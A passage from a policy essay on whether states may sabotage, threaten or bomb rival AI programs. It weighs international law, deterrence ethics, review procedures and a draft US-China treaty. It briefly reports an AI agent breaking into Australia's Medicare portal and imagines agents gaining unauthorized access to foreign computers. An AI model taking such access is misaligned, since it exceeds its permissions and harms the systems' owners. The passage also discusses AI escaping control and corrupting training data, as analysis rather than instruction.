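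One possible rule is that leaders should act on their own best estimate. People make most decisions this way, and a leader who believes everyone is about to die will find it hard to accept any other rule. However, the leader is a party to the conflict, probably distrusts the rival already, and may represent a country whose AI industry would benefit from the strike. The rule would also let the rival act on its own best estimate of the leader's program.

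A stricter rule would permit a strike only if it would do more good than harm on every reasonable estimate of the danger. This would protect people from attacks based only on one government's fears, but it may be too strict. If reasonable estimates range from almost no risk to near certainty, no strike could pass, even if the higher estimates were correct.

Measures that do more harm and are harder to undo should probably require stronger evidence. A disputed 2 percent chance of extinction is a strong reason to pay for safety research, demand inspections and negotiate limits, because these are worth doing even if the true chance is much lower. To justify bombing a laboratory in a nuclear-armed country, a government would need evidence about that particular project strong enough to convince well-informed people with no stake in the rivalry between the two countries. Yudkowsky and Soares might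 object that such evidence will come too late, which could be true if an AI suddenly began improving itself. But a government that strikes without it accepts a risk of nuclear war, which everyone agrees is real, to reduce a danger it cannot show exists.

If the danger was an accident, such strong evidence would often also persuade the people building the system. They might ignore it for fear that a rival would continue if they stopped, but the rival could test whether that was their reason by offering to stop first.

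## Sabotage and threats short of war

Most objections to bombing an AI laboratory concern the people inside it and the war that might follow. A government that covertly sabotaged a rival's training run might kill nobody and provoke no war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this milder sabotage to be enough under MAIM, and they hope the threat of it will usually make it unnecessary.

### Cyber sabotage and the ban on force

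In an article for the Lieber Institute, American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Jensen examine whether the United States could lawfully sabotage Chinese AI, though they say they are not advocating it. They consider cyber operations that would corrupt or block access to the data China uses to train AI systems. They don't think the United States could claim self-defense, so their case depends on finding operations that don't require that justification.

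Corn and Jensen begin with the ban on force in the UN Charter. If an operation is not a use of force, the saboteur does not have to show that an attack is imminent, so the long dispute over imminence does not arise. They think corrupting data would probably fall below the threshold for a use of force, like most cyber operations, even disruptive ones. They accept that some sabotage crosses it. Many lawyers think Stuxnet did, although no state has said so.

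Corn and Jensen also point out that states have long practiced sabotage in peacetime. In 1916, before the United States entered the First World War, Germany destroyed two million tons of war materials at a depot in New York harbor. They say that in the early 1980s the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a major pipeline disaster. Both operations were so destructive that it would be hard to argue today that either fell short of force, which makes them poor precedents for milder sabotage.

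An operation below that threshold may still be a prohibited intervention, which means coercing another state in matters that international law leaves to that state. Corn and Jensen think the intended outcome decides whether corrupting data is coercive. It might be coercive if the United States corrupted data to dictate what China does or to deprive China of a protected prerogative. They would judge each case separately because there is hardly any state practice. They conclude that no rule forbids cyber sabotage as such, just as none forbids espionage, and that a carefully designed operation might be lawful.

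Their reasoning is a problem for MAIM. A secret operation that makes a Chinese model perform poorly, without its engineers knowing why, makes no demand on anyone, so the state responsible could argue that it coerces nobody. But MAIM depends on an open threat, which is coercive, and the threat concerns a choice of technology that most governments regard as their own. Publicly threatening sabotage therefore makes it useful as a deterrent but also more likely to be illegal. A treaty could change this, since a state that had promised to limit its AI development could no longer call the subject purely its own affair.

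### Whether sovereignty itself forbids sabotage

Lawyers disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can break or only the principle behind more specific rules, such as the one against intervention. Britain has taken the second view of cyber operations since 2018. If Britain is right, Corn and Jensen's carefully designed operation breaks no rule.

Norway disagrees and holds that an operation can violate sovereignty even if it is neither a use of force nor a prohibited intervention, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit, an online reference. According to Chatham House, the Netherlands declared in 2019 that states may not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. France said more specifically the same year that a state's unauthorized intrusion into French systems may be a violation, as may any effects it produces on French territory by cyber means. Corrupting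 a French company's training data would fit both descriptions.

*Mapping the Position* counts 27 states that have individually stated a position on sovereignty in cyberspace, and 55 African Union states that have done so jointly. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, states have not agreed on how serious the effects of a remote operation must be to violate sovereignty, or on the criteria for judging them.

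China's view matters most here. *Sovereignty in Cyberspace from the Viewpoint of International Law* (2025) describes China and Russia as advocates of strict national control over digital infrastructure. Chatham House found it unclear whether China thinks an operation too mild to count as intervention can violate sovereignty. But if China found American malware in its leading AI laboratory, it would very probably say that the operation violated its sovereignty.

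| Act against a foreign AI program | Use of force? | Prohibited intervention? | Violation of sovereignty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretly copying files | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Secretly corrupting training data | Unlikely | Depends on the aim | Disputed, but yes for states that share France's view |
| Corrupting data after demanding that the project stop | Unlikely | Probably | Disputed, but yes for states that share France's view |
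| Wrecking large numbers of chips by cyberattack | Probably | Probably | Yes, if sovereignty is a rule |
| Bombing the data center | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Corn and Jensen may be right that no settled rule forbids the mildest sabotage. But if an American official relied on their argument and Chinese hackers then spoiled a training run at OpenAI, the official could call the sabotage hostile but not illegal.

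### Countermeasures and necessity

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility list several excuses a state may have for breaking a rule, and a state that commits sabotage might invoke two of them.

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer stop or make amends. If one government hacked another's banks, for instance, the victim might be entitled to disable the servers used in the attack, even though this would normally violate the other state's sovereignty. The victim has to prove that the other state had already broken an obligation. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit, courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", and a state that acts on an unfounded assessment may itself be responsible for an unlawful act.

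A government that trains a powerful model has usually broken no obligation, so other states have no grounds for countermeasures. Corn and Jensen similarly think that China's AI research is in most cases not a prohibited intervention against the United States. A company's conduct is not automatically attributed to its government, so even Australia, whose Medicare portal an OpenAI agent broke into, would have to show that the United States had failed in some duty of its own.

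A state that lacks the skill to respond to a cyberattack might want a more capable ally to do it. Delerue examines what eleven states have said about countermeasures by states that are not themselves injured in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, and finds that only six clearly support such countermeasures in some form. He distinguishes helping an injured state at its request from responding to the breach of an obligation owed to a whole group of states. The second kind would matter under an AI treaty, because each member would owe its promise to all the others. If a member broke the treaty, the others might be able to disrupt its project lawfully. The treaty would give them no such right against a country that never joined, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

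The plea of necessity, which Hungary made over the Danube dams, looks more promising because it requires no earlier wrong by the other state. According to Cyber Law Toolkit's *Plea of necessity*, breaking the obligation must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. The state making the plea must not seriously impair another state's essential interests or have contributed substantially to the danger. Norway gives the example of a cyberattack that runs through computers in a third country, where the victim may sometimes disrupt it even though that country has done nothing wrong.

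A danger from AI could threaten an essential interest, but the other conditions are much harder to meet. The Netherlands requires the harm to be imminent and "objectively verifiable", and nobody can yet verify that a particular project will end in catastrophe. China and the United States would probably each regard their own AI industry as an essential interest. Each has also contributed to the race that makes the other's project dangerous, so neither is well placed to plead necessity. A country outside the race would have a better claim, but probably lacks the means to carry out sabotage.

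Some lawyers distrust the plea even in ordinary cyber cases. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an essay in the *Texas Law Review*, warns that the plea is especially open to abuse and that frequent use could lead to misperception and escalation.

Neither countermeasures nor necessity can excuse force, so a government could not rely on either to justify wrecking a data center. Under the Commission's articles, countermeasures may not affect the duty to refrain from the threat or use of force. The articles are less explicit about necessity, which leaves some room to argue about minor uses of force. But the Charter already specifies when states may use force, and a general exception for emergencies would make the limits in Article 51 almost pointless. France says the measures it takes on grounds of necessity "remain peaceful".

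### Separate rules for limited force

Many philosophers would permit some things the law forbids, and some think limited force needs its own moral rules. In *From Jus ad Bellum to Jus ad Vim* (2013), Brunstetter and Braun proposed such rules for drone strikes, no-fly zones and other force short of war. They took the idea from Walzer, who calls the ethics of these measures *jus ad vim*, the just use of force.

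Their rules are looser than those for war in some ways. A state may respond with force to injuries too small to justify a war, such as an attack on an embassy or the kidnapping of its citizens. It must try diplomacy first, but less exhaustively. In other ways the rules are stricter. The state must take more care to spare civilians than in a war, and it may not justify killing them by claiming an extreme emergency. They also set the condition about escalation, which is that limited force likely to lead to war must meet the stricter conditions for starting one.

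Brunstetter and Braun suggest an exception to this last rule. If Iran were about to acquire nuclear weapons and limited force had a good chance of preventing it, they think a state should try limited force even if failure would lead to war. They leave open what to do when the threat is "looming instead of imminent". A government that wanted to sabotage a superintelligence project would claim the exception, and the rule would then no longer guard against escalation where escalation would be worst.

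The philosopher Helen Frowe (2016), in *On the Redundancy of Jus ad Vim*, argued that a separate theory of limited force is unnecessary because the ordinary principles, properly understood, already cover it. Brunstetter (2016), in *Jus ad Vim*, replied that there is a gray area between law enforcement and war, which Frowe overlooked because she judges everything by revisionist theory. She answered that her criticisms did not depend on revisionism, because on any plausible version of just-war theory, proportionality includes the harms of escalation, and its conditions apply throughout a conflict. She also accused him of confusing a gap in the law with a gap in morality.

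Frowe has the better argument, at least about AI. The hypothetical air strike, with its 5 percent chance of starting a war, broke even when the chance of catastrophe was about 3.1 percent. If sabotage removes half as much of the danger but has only a 0.5 percent chance of starting the same war, it breaks even at about 0.6 percent. Under ordinary proportionality, a government may sabotage a project on weaker evidence than it would need to bomb it, so no new principle is needed.

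Still, Brunstetter and Braun noticed that governments use force more often and with less care when it becomes easier to use. American drone strikes in Pakistan increased sixfold under President Obama, and the targets widened from senior leaders to people whose behavior merely looked suspicious. The careless strikes would be wrong under Frowe's principles, but governments would still be tempted to use force this way, and cyber sabotage is even easier to use than drones.

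### What sabotage saves and what it costs

Sabotage is much easier to justify than bombing when the attacker has picked the wrong target. A harmless project can resume after losing two months of work, and its owners can in principle receive compensation, but no one can compensate engineers killed in an air strike. This advantage depends on the method, however, since cutting the electricity to a data center could also cut it to a hospital.

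Reversible damage also tends to achieve less. MIRI points out that developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice the interference and could return to an earlier saved version. Its analysis also draws on tabletop exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments. The players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed them, but the analyst had not seen sabotage or even air strikes stop one. These exercises are weak evidence because the organizers decide how well sabotage works, but they suggest that a government might have to sabotage a project repeatedly to stop it.

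Secrecy creates moral problems of its own. Webster thought the British should have warned the people on the *Caroline*, but a saboteur who gives a warning may lose the chance to act. Nobody outside the attacking government can examine the evidence, so mistakes may never be discovered. The victims of a mistake also don't know whom to ask for compensation.

Deniability also makes sabotage less useful as a message. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer who doesn't know who might carry it out. That may be true of the risk in general. But they also want early sabotage to show a rival that it has crossed a line, and a government that doesn't know who attacked it cannot know whose line it crossed or what would satisfy the attacker.

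The victim of sabotage may not know that an attack has happened, because training runs often go wrong through faulty hardware or programming mistakes. Once a laboratory expects sabotage, its managers may blame a foreign government for their own bug, and their government may retaliate for an attack that never happened. They may also mistake a real intrusion for preparation for war.

Sabotage could also make an accident more likely. Corrupted data might produce a system that behaves in ways its builders don't expect, which may be the danger the saboteur wanted to prevent. Builders who can't trust their records also can't rely on their safety tests. They might also shut out independent researchers and move staff from safety to security. A saboteur who fears an accident therefore has a strong reason to prefer measures that stop a system from running over measures that change how it behaves, while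 one who fears only domination has less reason to care about the difference.

### Threatening what it would be wrong to do

If threats always worked, a government would never have to sabotage anything and would avoid these drawbacks. The ethical question is whether it may threaten an attack that it would be wrong to carry out. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening to use force is illegal if using it would be illegal.

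Moral philosophers worked on the question during the Cold War, when the superpowers threatened to kill millions of civilians to prevent a war. *Deterrence and Deontology* (McMahan 1985) distinguishes two principles that critics of nuclear deterrence relied on: that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, and that it is wrong to *intend* what it would be wrong to do, even conditionally. The second would permit a bluff. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence but thought the argument from wrongful intentions was a bad reason to oppose it.

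The best-known challenge to that argument comes from Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation and defines it by four conditions, which the defender must believe reasonably and correctly:

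1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offense, the defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the offense occurs. A bluff would probably fail.
2. The intention would very likely deter the offense.
3. The offense and the retaliation would both do enormous harm, and the retaliation would do about as much as the offense or less.
4. If the offense occurred, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

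Kavka also assumes that when a great many lives are at stake and people will suffer serious injustice otherwise, one should do whatever has the best expected consequences, provided it carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing innocent people.

The first paradox is that, under these conditions, it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. Retaliating would be wrong by the fourth condition, but forming the intention to retaliate will very likely prevent a catastrophe, and the defender will very likely never have to act on it.

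This conflicts with what Kavka calls the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. The principle seems obvious. If I decide to kill my neighbor the next time he insults me, I am a bad person even if he never insults me again. Kavka replies that deterrent intentions are unusual because they have effects of their own. The defender forms the intention so that the occasion for acting on it will never arise, and may have no desire to retaliate.

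A second paradox is that a rational and moral leader cannot sincerely intend to retaliate, because such a leader knows that there would be conclusive reasons not to. The leader can promise to retaliate and try to mean it, but the attempt will fail if the leader remains rational and good. A worse leader, who cares more about revenge than about innocent lives, could more easily form the intention, which is the right thing to do.

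That leads to the third paradox, that if the good leader can't form the intention, it may be right for the leader to become a worse person who can. Kavka compares this with making a threat believable by handing control to someone eager for revenge or to a machine that retaliates automatically, except that here the leader's own future self takes that role.

Philosophers have tried to resolve the first paradox by rejecting one half of it. Some say that forming the intention is wrong, however many lives it would save. David Gauthier argued that if it is rational to form the intention, it is rational to carry it out. David Lewis sided with Kavka against Gauthier in *Devil's Bargains*, but warned that many cases of deterrence don't produce the paradox.

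### What makes a threat of sabotage credible

Kavka's argument depends heavily on the threat being likely to work. According to MIRI's analysis of MAIM, this requires that a rival be unable to get what it wants without crossing a line that others can monitor and explain clearly. The rival must also believe that the others are able and willing to respond, and the harm from the response must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain. Finally, the rival must take some account of harms and benefits when it decides what to do.

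MIRI thinks MAIM has trouble meeting most of these conditions, especially the one about the line. Developers can approach full automation of AI research in many small steps, none of which seems worth a confrontation. They cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and later improvements can make an existing model considerably more capable, so a foreign government has little chance of knowing when they have crossed the line. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. MIRI objects that this is circular, because the threat is believable only if the attacker can already see what the inspections are supposed to reveal.

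Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need a precise line. No rival seems eager to test how destructive a cyberattack must be to provoke a US nuclear response. Laws also affect what people do despite using vague words such as "reasonable". This is a fair reply, but courts can explain what "reasonable" means before anyone is punished, whereas a government that misjudges MAIM's line may not find out until it is attacked.

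The threat of sabotage may also fail to deter a state from continuing its program. Rehman and his RAND colleagues point out that a state that gives up its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats could still steer a determined rival toward less risky methods, and that having to protect its project would slow it down. They are probably right, but slowing a rival achieves less than deterring it.

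MIRI distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. In deterrence by denial, a state threatens to make an action fail. In deterrence by punishment, it threatens to make its rival regret the action even if it succeeds. MAIM relies mostly on denial, which strategists often consider more stable. But if sabotage only delays a project that might bring world domination, the threat of sabotage may not deter a rival. MIRI expects that MAIM would then have to rely on attacks on targets unrelated to AI. It also notes that governments tend to avoid risk, so a good chance of losing a huge investment might still deter some of them.

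### Whether the paradox fits MAIM

Sabotage under MAIM would come before the feared harm and might prevent it, whereas destroying an enemy's cities in retaliation would not bring back anyone the enemy had killed. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore criticize people who judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation.

If disabling the project would be justified when the time came, Kavka's fourth condition does not hold and there is no paradox. The government intends something permissible and may announce that intention. The defense of the threat then depends on the defense of the sabotage, so any objection to the sabotage also counts against the threat.

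Suppose instead that the sabotage would be wrong, perhaps because the evidence is poor or the risk of war is too high. The government might still want to threaten it in the hope of never having to act. By Kavka's argument, the threat would be permissible only if it was very likely to work, since otherwise the government runs a serious risk of carrying out the wrongful sabotage. If MIRI's doubts are even partly correct, MAIM fails this test. The government would also struggle to avoid the problem by bluffing, because a rival could continue its project and see whether the milder sabotage began.

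The final step on MAIM's ladder, attacks on targets unrelated to AI, is much closer to Kavka's case. Wrecking a rival's ports would harm innocent people and do little to stop a superintelligence, so there would usually be conclusive reasons not to do it. Those reasons would be just as strong if milder sabotage had failed, which is when MIRI thinks a government would be most tempted to rely on punishment. The less able a government is to disable its rival's project, the more its threats resemble the nuclear threats that troubled Kavka, but with less assurance that they will work.

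Another defense of deterrent threats avoids the paradox by limiting whom they may harm. Farrell, in *Justification of Deterrent Violence*, argues that some deterrent violence is justified on the same grounds as self-defense. If someone's wrongful conduct forces another person to choose between harming him and being harmed, it is fair for the wrongdoer to suffer the harm. This argument could justify threatening to disable the machines of a director who knowingly runs a reckless project. It would not justify threatening dockworkers or hospital patients, who have forced no such choice on anyone. The argument also does not clearly apply to a government that builds a superintelligence only because it fears that its rival is building one.

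Kavka's third paradox also has a practical version in government. To make rivals believe its threat, a state would have to prepare the sabotage, appoint people willing to order it and perhaps let them act without asking permission. Those preparations would remain in place even if the intelligence later proved weak. A president who wanted to hold back would then have to overrule the officials whose readiness to attack had made the threat believable, and might have only hours to do it.

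## Who may decide to use force

An American president with only hours to call off an attack on a Chinese laboratory would be judging a dispute to which the United States was a party. China's leaders would have the same problem if they were considering an attack on an American laboratory. States could limit such decisions by agreeing on a rule about preventive force, or hand them to someone else.

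### A license for everyone

In *Preventive War* (2004), the legal philosopher David Luban asks what would happen if every state could rely on the same justification for preventive war. He concludes that a general license would make wars too frequent and too routine. This is a rule-consequentialist argument, meaning that it judges rules by the results of people generally accepting them. Luban rejects Walzer's view that the ban on striking first rests on the rights of states and peoples. He thinks the ban matters mainly because it prevents wars, so his argument does not depend on valuing sovereignty.

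A license to strike preventively can create some of the danger it is supposed to remove. Suppose two rivals would both rather avoid a war, but each suspects that the other might attack its AI program. If other states reliably punish whoever strikes first, each rival can expect some restraint from the other. If they accept preventive strikes as legitimate, each rival has more reason to fear one, and therefore more reason to strike first. The number of licenses also grows quickly with the number of states. If five states all feared each other's programs, each could attack the other four, for a total of 20 licenses. Ten states would hold 90. Most of the alarms that led states to use these licenses would probably be false.

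A defender of force could reply that a few more wars would be justified if the license to use force made extinction less likely. It might not, because governments that expected an attack would have a reason to hide their programs and finish them sooner.

### The exception for rogue states

Luban allows preventive war against serious threats from rogue states, which are, roughly, states that are militaristic, hold an ideology favoring violence, have a record of violence, and are becoming more able to do harm. Shue (2005) nevertheless read Luban's article as largely a defense of the Bush administration's policy. The exception can look narrow or wide depending on which states a government is willing to call rogue.

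The exception fits AI programs badly. Luban excludes threats to a country's interest in a higher standard of living, so a government could not bomb a laboratory to protect its own software industry. He also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate actions. It is debatable whether this second exclusion covers accidents, since engineers start an intelligence recursion deliberately but do not intend the catastrophe. He makes both exclusions because the doctrine would otherwise justify too many wars. That counts against treating accidents as grounds for force, because every country with a leading laboratory creates some risk of one.

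The fear of domination fits better, provided the builder has a violent record. North Korea might qualify, but it is unlikely to get enough chips to build a superintelligence. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, but its AI companies are far behind, and it has thousands of nuclear weapons. The most likely builders are the United States and China, and each could make a case against the other. Americans would cite China's threats against Taiwan. The Chinese would cite the invasion of Iraq and two bombing campaigns against Iran, and could add that China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

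### The same rule for Washington and Beijing

Barnett and Scher think countries might take substantial action against foreign AI development because it could upset the balance of power. That reasoning applies no matter which country is developing the AI. Anyone who proposes a rule for American strikes should therefore check what the rule would allow China to do.

| Rule: a state may attack a foreign AI program if... | May the United States attack China? | May China attack the United States? |
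|---|---|---|
| the program could let a rival dominate it | Yes, once China is close enough | Yes, and probably sooner, because American companies are ahead |
| the program could escape its builders' control | Yes, if Chinese safeguards are too weak | Yes, if American safeguards are too weak |
| the builder is a rogue state | Only if China is one | Only if the United States is one |
| the builder refuses limits and inspections that the attacker already accepts | Not now, because the United States does not accept them | Not now, because China does not accept them |

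A rule that only democracies may strike, which an American might want, would not restrain China, because China has no reason to accept it. There are good reasons to prefer that a democracy build a superintelligence if anyone must, but a country's form of government has little effect on whether an AI system escapes control.

The last rule in the table is the most promising because a state has to give something up before it can invoke the rule. It is also the only one that would not encourage either country to attack as its rival gets closer to a superintelligence. Somebody would still have to decide whether the builder had really refused and the attacker had really complied.

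### Whose safety the attacker has in mind

The traditional condition of right intention allows mixed motives. A government can still have a just cause even if its companies would profit from an attack, but it should be willing to act the same way if they gained nothing.

A government that is building a superintelligence can honestly claim that it wants to stop a rival from dominating it, which is a claim of self-defense, though it may not succeed. Its claim to be protecting everyone is much harder to believe, because it could reduce the danger to everyone by stopping its own project, without killing or spying on anyone. If it has not seriously offered to stop, its use of force also fails the test of necessity.

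A government's leaders could object that pausing their own AI program alone would achieve little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. This is a good reason not to rely on a pause by one country, but it does not excuse a government from offering a joint pause.

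Outsiders have to judge leaders' motives by their conduct. A government is probably not acting for safety if it would bomb a rival's reckless laboratory but only telephone an ally about an equally reckless one, if it copies the rival's model before wrecking the data center, or if it uses the months it has gained to finish its own superintelligence. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead with China. If he attacked a Chinese laboratory and said he had done it for humanity, few people outside the United States would believe him, even if he was telling the truth.

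Courts disqualify judges who have a stake in a case. Nobody has to show that such a judge is corrupt, because a stake can lead even an honest judge to misjudge the evidence. The leaders of a country in an AI race have a far larger stake than most disqualified judges, and they may be judging evidence that nobody else has seen.

### Review before and after an attack

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane designed institutions to deal with this bias. Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, start from the basic human rights of all persons, and not only those of the attacker's citizens. They argue that preventive war is justifiable only within a framework of rules that protects vulnerable countries from unjustified attacks without making the risks of inaction unacceptable. The proposal works roughly as follows:

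1. A state that wants to use preventive force presents its evidence to an international body, in the first instance the Security Council. It agrees in advance to answer for the results.
2. Other states examine the evidence and decide whether to approve the attack.
3. After an attack, an impartial body investigates whether the threat was real and whether the attackers behaved as they had promised. If they were wrong, they face penalties, such as paying compensation. States that opposed a justified attack can also be held to account.
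4. If the Council fails to act, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies, with the same duties to submit to review.

The third step discourages states from exaggerating a threat, because they would have to pay compensation if they were wrong. Under this scheme, the United States would have had to promise in 2003 to compensate Iraq if investigators found no forbidden weapons. American officials might then have listened more carefully to the specialists who thought the aluminum tubes were for rockets.

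Judging a preventive attack afterward would be harder for an AI laboratory than for Iraq, where investigators could search for weapons. Investigators would have to decide whether the destroyed system would have escaped control or been used for conquest. They could usefully check whether the attacker had reported its evidence honestly, but they might never learn whether the danger was real. It is also hard to imagine who would make the United States or China pay compensation.

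The coalition of democracies raises a problem of fairness, because if it were judging a Chinese program, many of its members would be American allies and China would have no vote. Buchanan and Keohane could reply that democratic governments must defend their decisions before voters and a free press. That is a real advantage, but democracies led the invasion of Iraq. A coalition that needed broad agreement might still have stopped the war, since France and Germany, also democracies, opposed it.

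The procedure could also take too long, since a government might have only weeks to act before an AI's recursive self-improvement went too far. The government might also refuse to show foreign diplomats what its spies had found. States could settle some of this before a crisis by agreeing what evidence would count and who could see it. Agreement would be easier then because no government would yet know whether it would be the accuser or the accused.

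Banta (2020) calls the whole approach a folly in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, which also covers a separate proposal by the political scientist Michael Doyle. Banta describes these schemes as meant to ensure that states evaluate distant threats accurately and that any resulting war is proportionate. The second aim is harder to achieve, because a committee that votes for a limited strike on one data center cannot ensure that the country under attack will limit its response.

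Some critics also deny that any procedure can turn prevention into defense, because the attacker kills people over an aggression that it only expects. Review by impartial states would make the forecast more reliable, but a fair vote would not make the guards and technicians in the laboratory any more morally liable to be killed. At most, the vote would support the claim that killing them was the lesser evil.

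### The Security Council and the veto

The United Nations Security Council can already authorize preventive force, since it may act against a threat to the peace before any attack is imminent. Chapter VII of the UN Charter also lets it call for provisional measures or impose sanctions, and UN members must carry out its binding decisions.

The Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear programs, but it did not authorize attacks on those programs. The philosopher John Lango has asked whether preventive war by the United Nations could satisfy just-war principles. A lawful vote would not settle that question, because the Council, like a single government, can approve a disproportionate attack.

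The Security Council cannot authorize force against the leading AI powers, because the United States and China can each veto a resolution aimed at its own program. The Charter makes a party to a dispute abstain from Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not from votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes, which they could use to protect their own programs or those of friendly states. No state can veto a General Assembly resolution, but the Assembly can only recommend action.

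The Security Council would work best if the United States and China agreed to stop a third country. Such an agreement might be useful, but it would put the strictest controls on the states with the weakest programs. Still, the founders of the United Nations had a reason for the veto. They did not want the organization to go to war with a great power, and they would be unlikely to have made an exception for one with nuclear weapons and a superintelligence project.

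### What MIRI's draft would allow

A report by Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues at MIRI contains the full text of a possible treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

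The rules on force are much more detailed than Yudkowsky's call for air strikes. Any member may take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or another actor is working, or is about to work, toward superintelligence in breach of the limits. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips, disabling facilities and military attacks on hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member first tries measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council.

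The attacker must also publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory, change a regime or pursue broader military aims. Other members promise not to treat a proper Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate for it.

These conditions address some of the doubts about right intention. The attackers would have accepted the same limits, so they could not strike a rival and then continue racing to build AI. The ban on ulterior aims and the public statement would also give others a standard for judging the attackers' conduct. Abecassis describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it with earlier alliances between former enemies facing an urgent common threat.

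The treaty's weakness is that a member that believes it has credible evidence can attack without anyone's approval. An Executive Council reviews the attack afterward, but its first members would be the United States and China, and it decides by consensus, so either country could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified. To settle doubts quickly, the treaty requires a member accused of a violation to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and clarify within five days. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough for members to wait before attacking, but the treaty does not require them to.

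| Arrangement | Who approves an attack first? | Who reviews it afterward? | What can the United States and China block? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto | No fixed procedure | Any attack on their own programs |
| Buchanan and Keohane | An international body or, failing that, a coalition of democracies | An impartial body | Much less on paper, though penalties against them would be hard to enforce |
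| Scher and colleagues | Nobody, if a member has credible evidence | The United States and China, by consensus | Any finding against their own attacks |

### Whether a treaty can bind countries that never joined

The draft applies Protective Actions to both members and non-members, and it presumes that anyone who exceeds the limits without authorization is trying to build a superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, four times the limit, to train R1, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. A country outside the treaty could therefore become a target for repeating what a private company had done by the end of January 2025. Webster put the burden of proof on the state that used force, whereas this presumption puts much of it on the target.

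States can consent in advance to intervention in their own territory, and Buchanan and Keohane explore how they might do so in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*. African Union members have similarly accepted that the Union may intervene in a member state to stop genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. If China freely joined MIRI's proposed treaty and then broke it, it could not complain that it had never agreed to enforcement.

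Countries can accept obligations to one another by treaty, but under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot bind a country that has not consented. A treaty also cannot override the UN Charter's ban on force, because the Charter prevails when a member's obligations conflict. The draft treaty cites Article 51 of the Charter and states that self-defense may require "pre-emptive actions", but its members would still need to show that Article 51 covered the case.

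The same problem arises when a member leaves. It must give a year's notice and, during that year, hand over or disable its large groups of chips. The other members can fairly insist on this because it accepted the duty when it joined. But the draft keeps the country open to attack after it has left, when its consent no longer applies. Scher and colleagues point out that the Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after it had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those sanctions got their legal force from Chapter VII of the UN Charter, not from the treaty.

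That precedent suggests a better way to bind outsiders. If the United States and China agreed on limits, they could ask the Security Council to impose them on every UN member. The Council did something comparable in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The two countries would need at least seven more votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. Outsiders would then be legally bound by the limits, and the Council could decide separately whether a breach justified force.

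Members of an agreement could do much without the authority to use force. They could refuse to sell chips to outsiders, which would not break any general rule against force. MIRI argues that an agreement could work without every country, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter violations.

The treaty might also carry moral weight against a country it did not legally bind. That country would have had a public warning and an offer to join on stated terms, and it could hardly insist on its own right to consent while endangering foreigners without theirs. But if it was training a harmless model, this argument would fail no matter how many countries had signed the treaty.

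### Where US-China talks stand

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist. They describe a possible path that begins with joint declarations, limited disclosure and direct lines between officials, and reaches binding limits only after several stages. The United States and China have started on the early stages.

China's commerce ministry reported on September 24, 2026, that China and the United States had held their first dialogue on AI during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House and China's State Council then announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits, with another exchange in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American name for the dialogue, "Super Intelligence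 Dialogue", is misleading because Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The Chinese call it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The channel could help with accidents. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted by VOA, thought a likely reason to use it would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on how serious an incident must be before they told each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

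In a speech before Trump and Xi met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he planned to advance the dialogue at the summit in Shenzhen.

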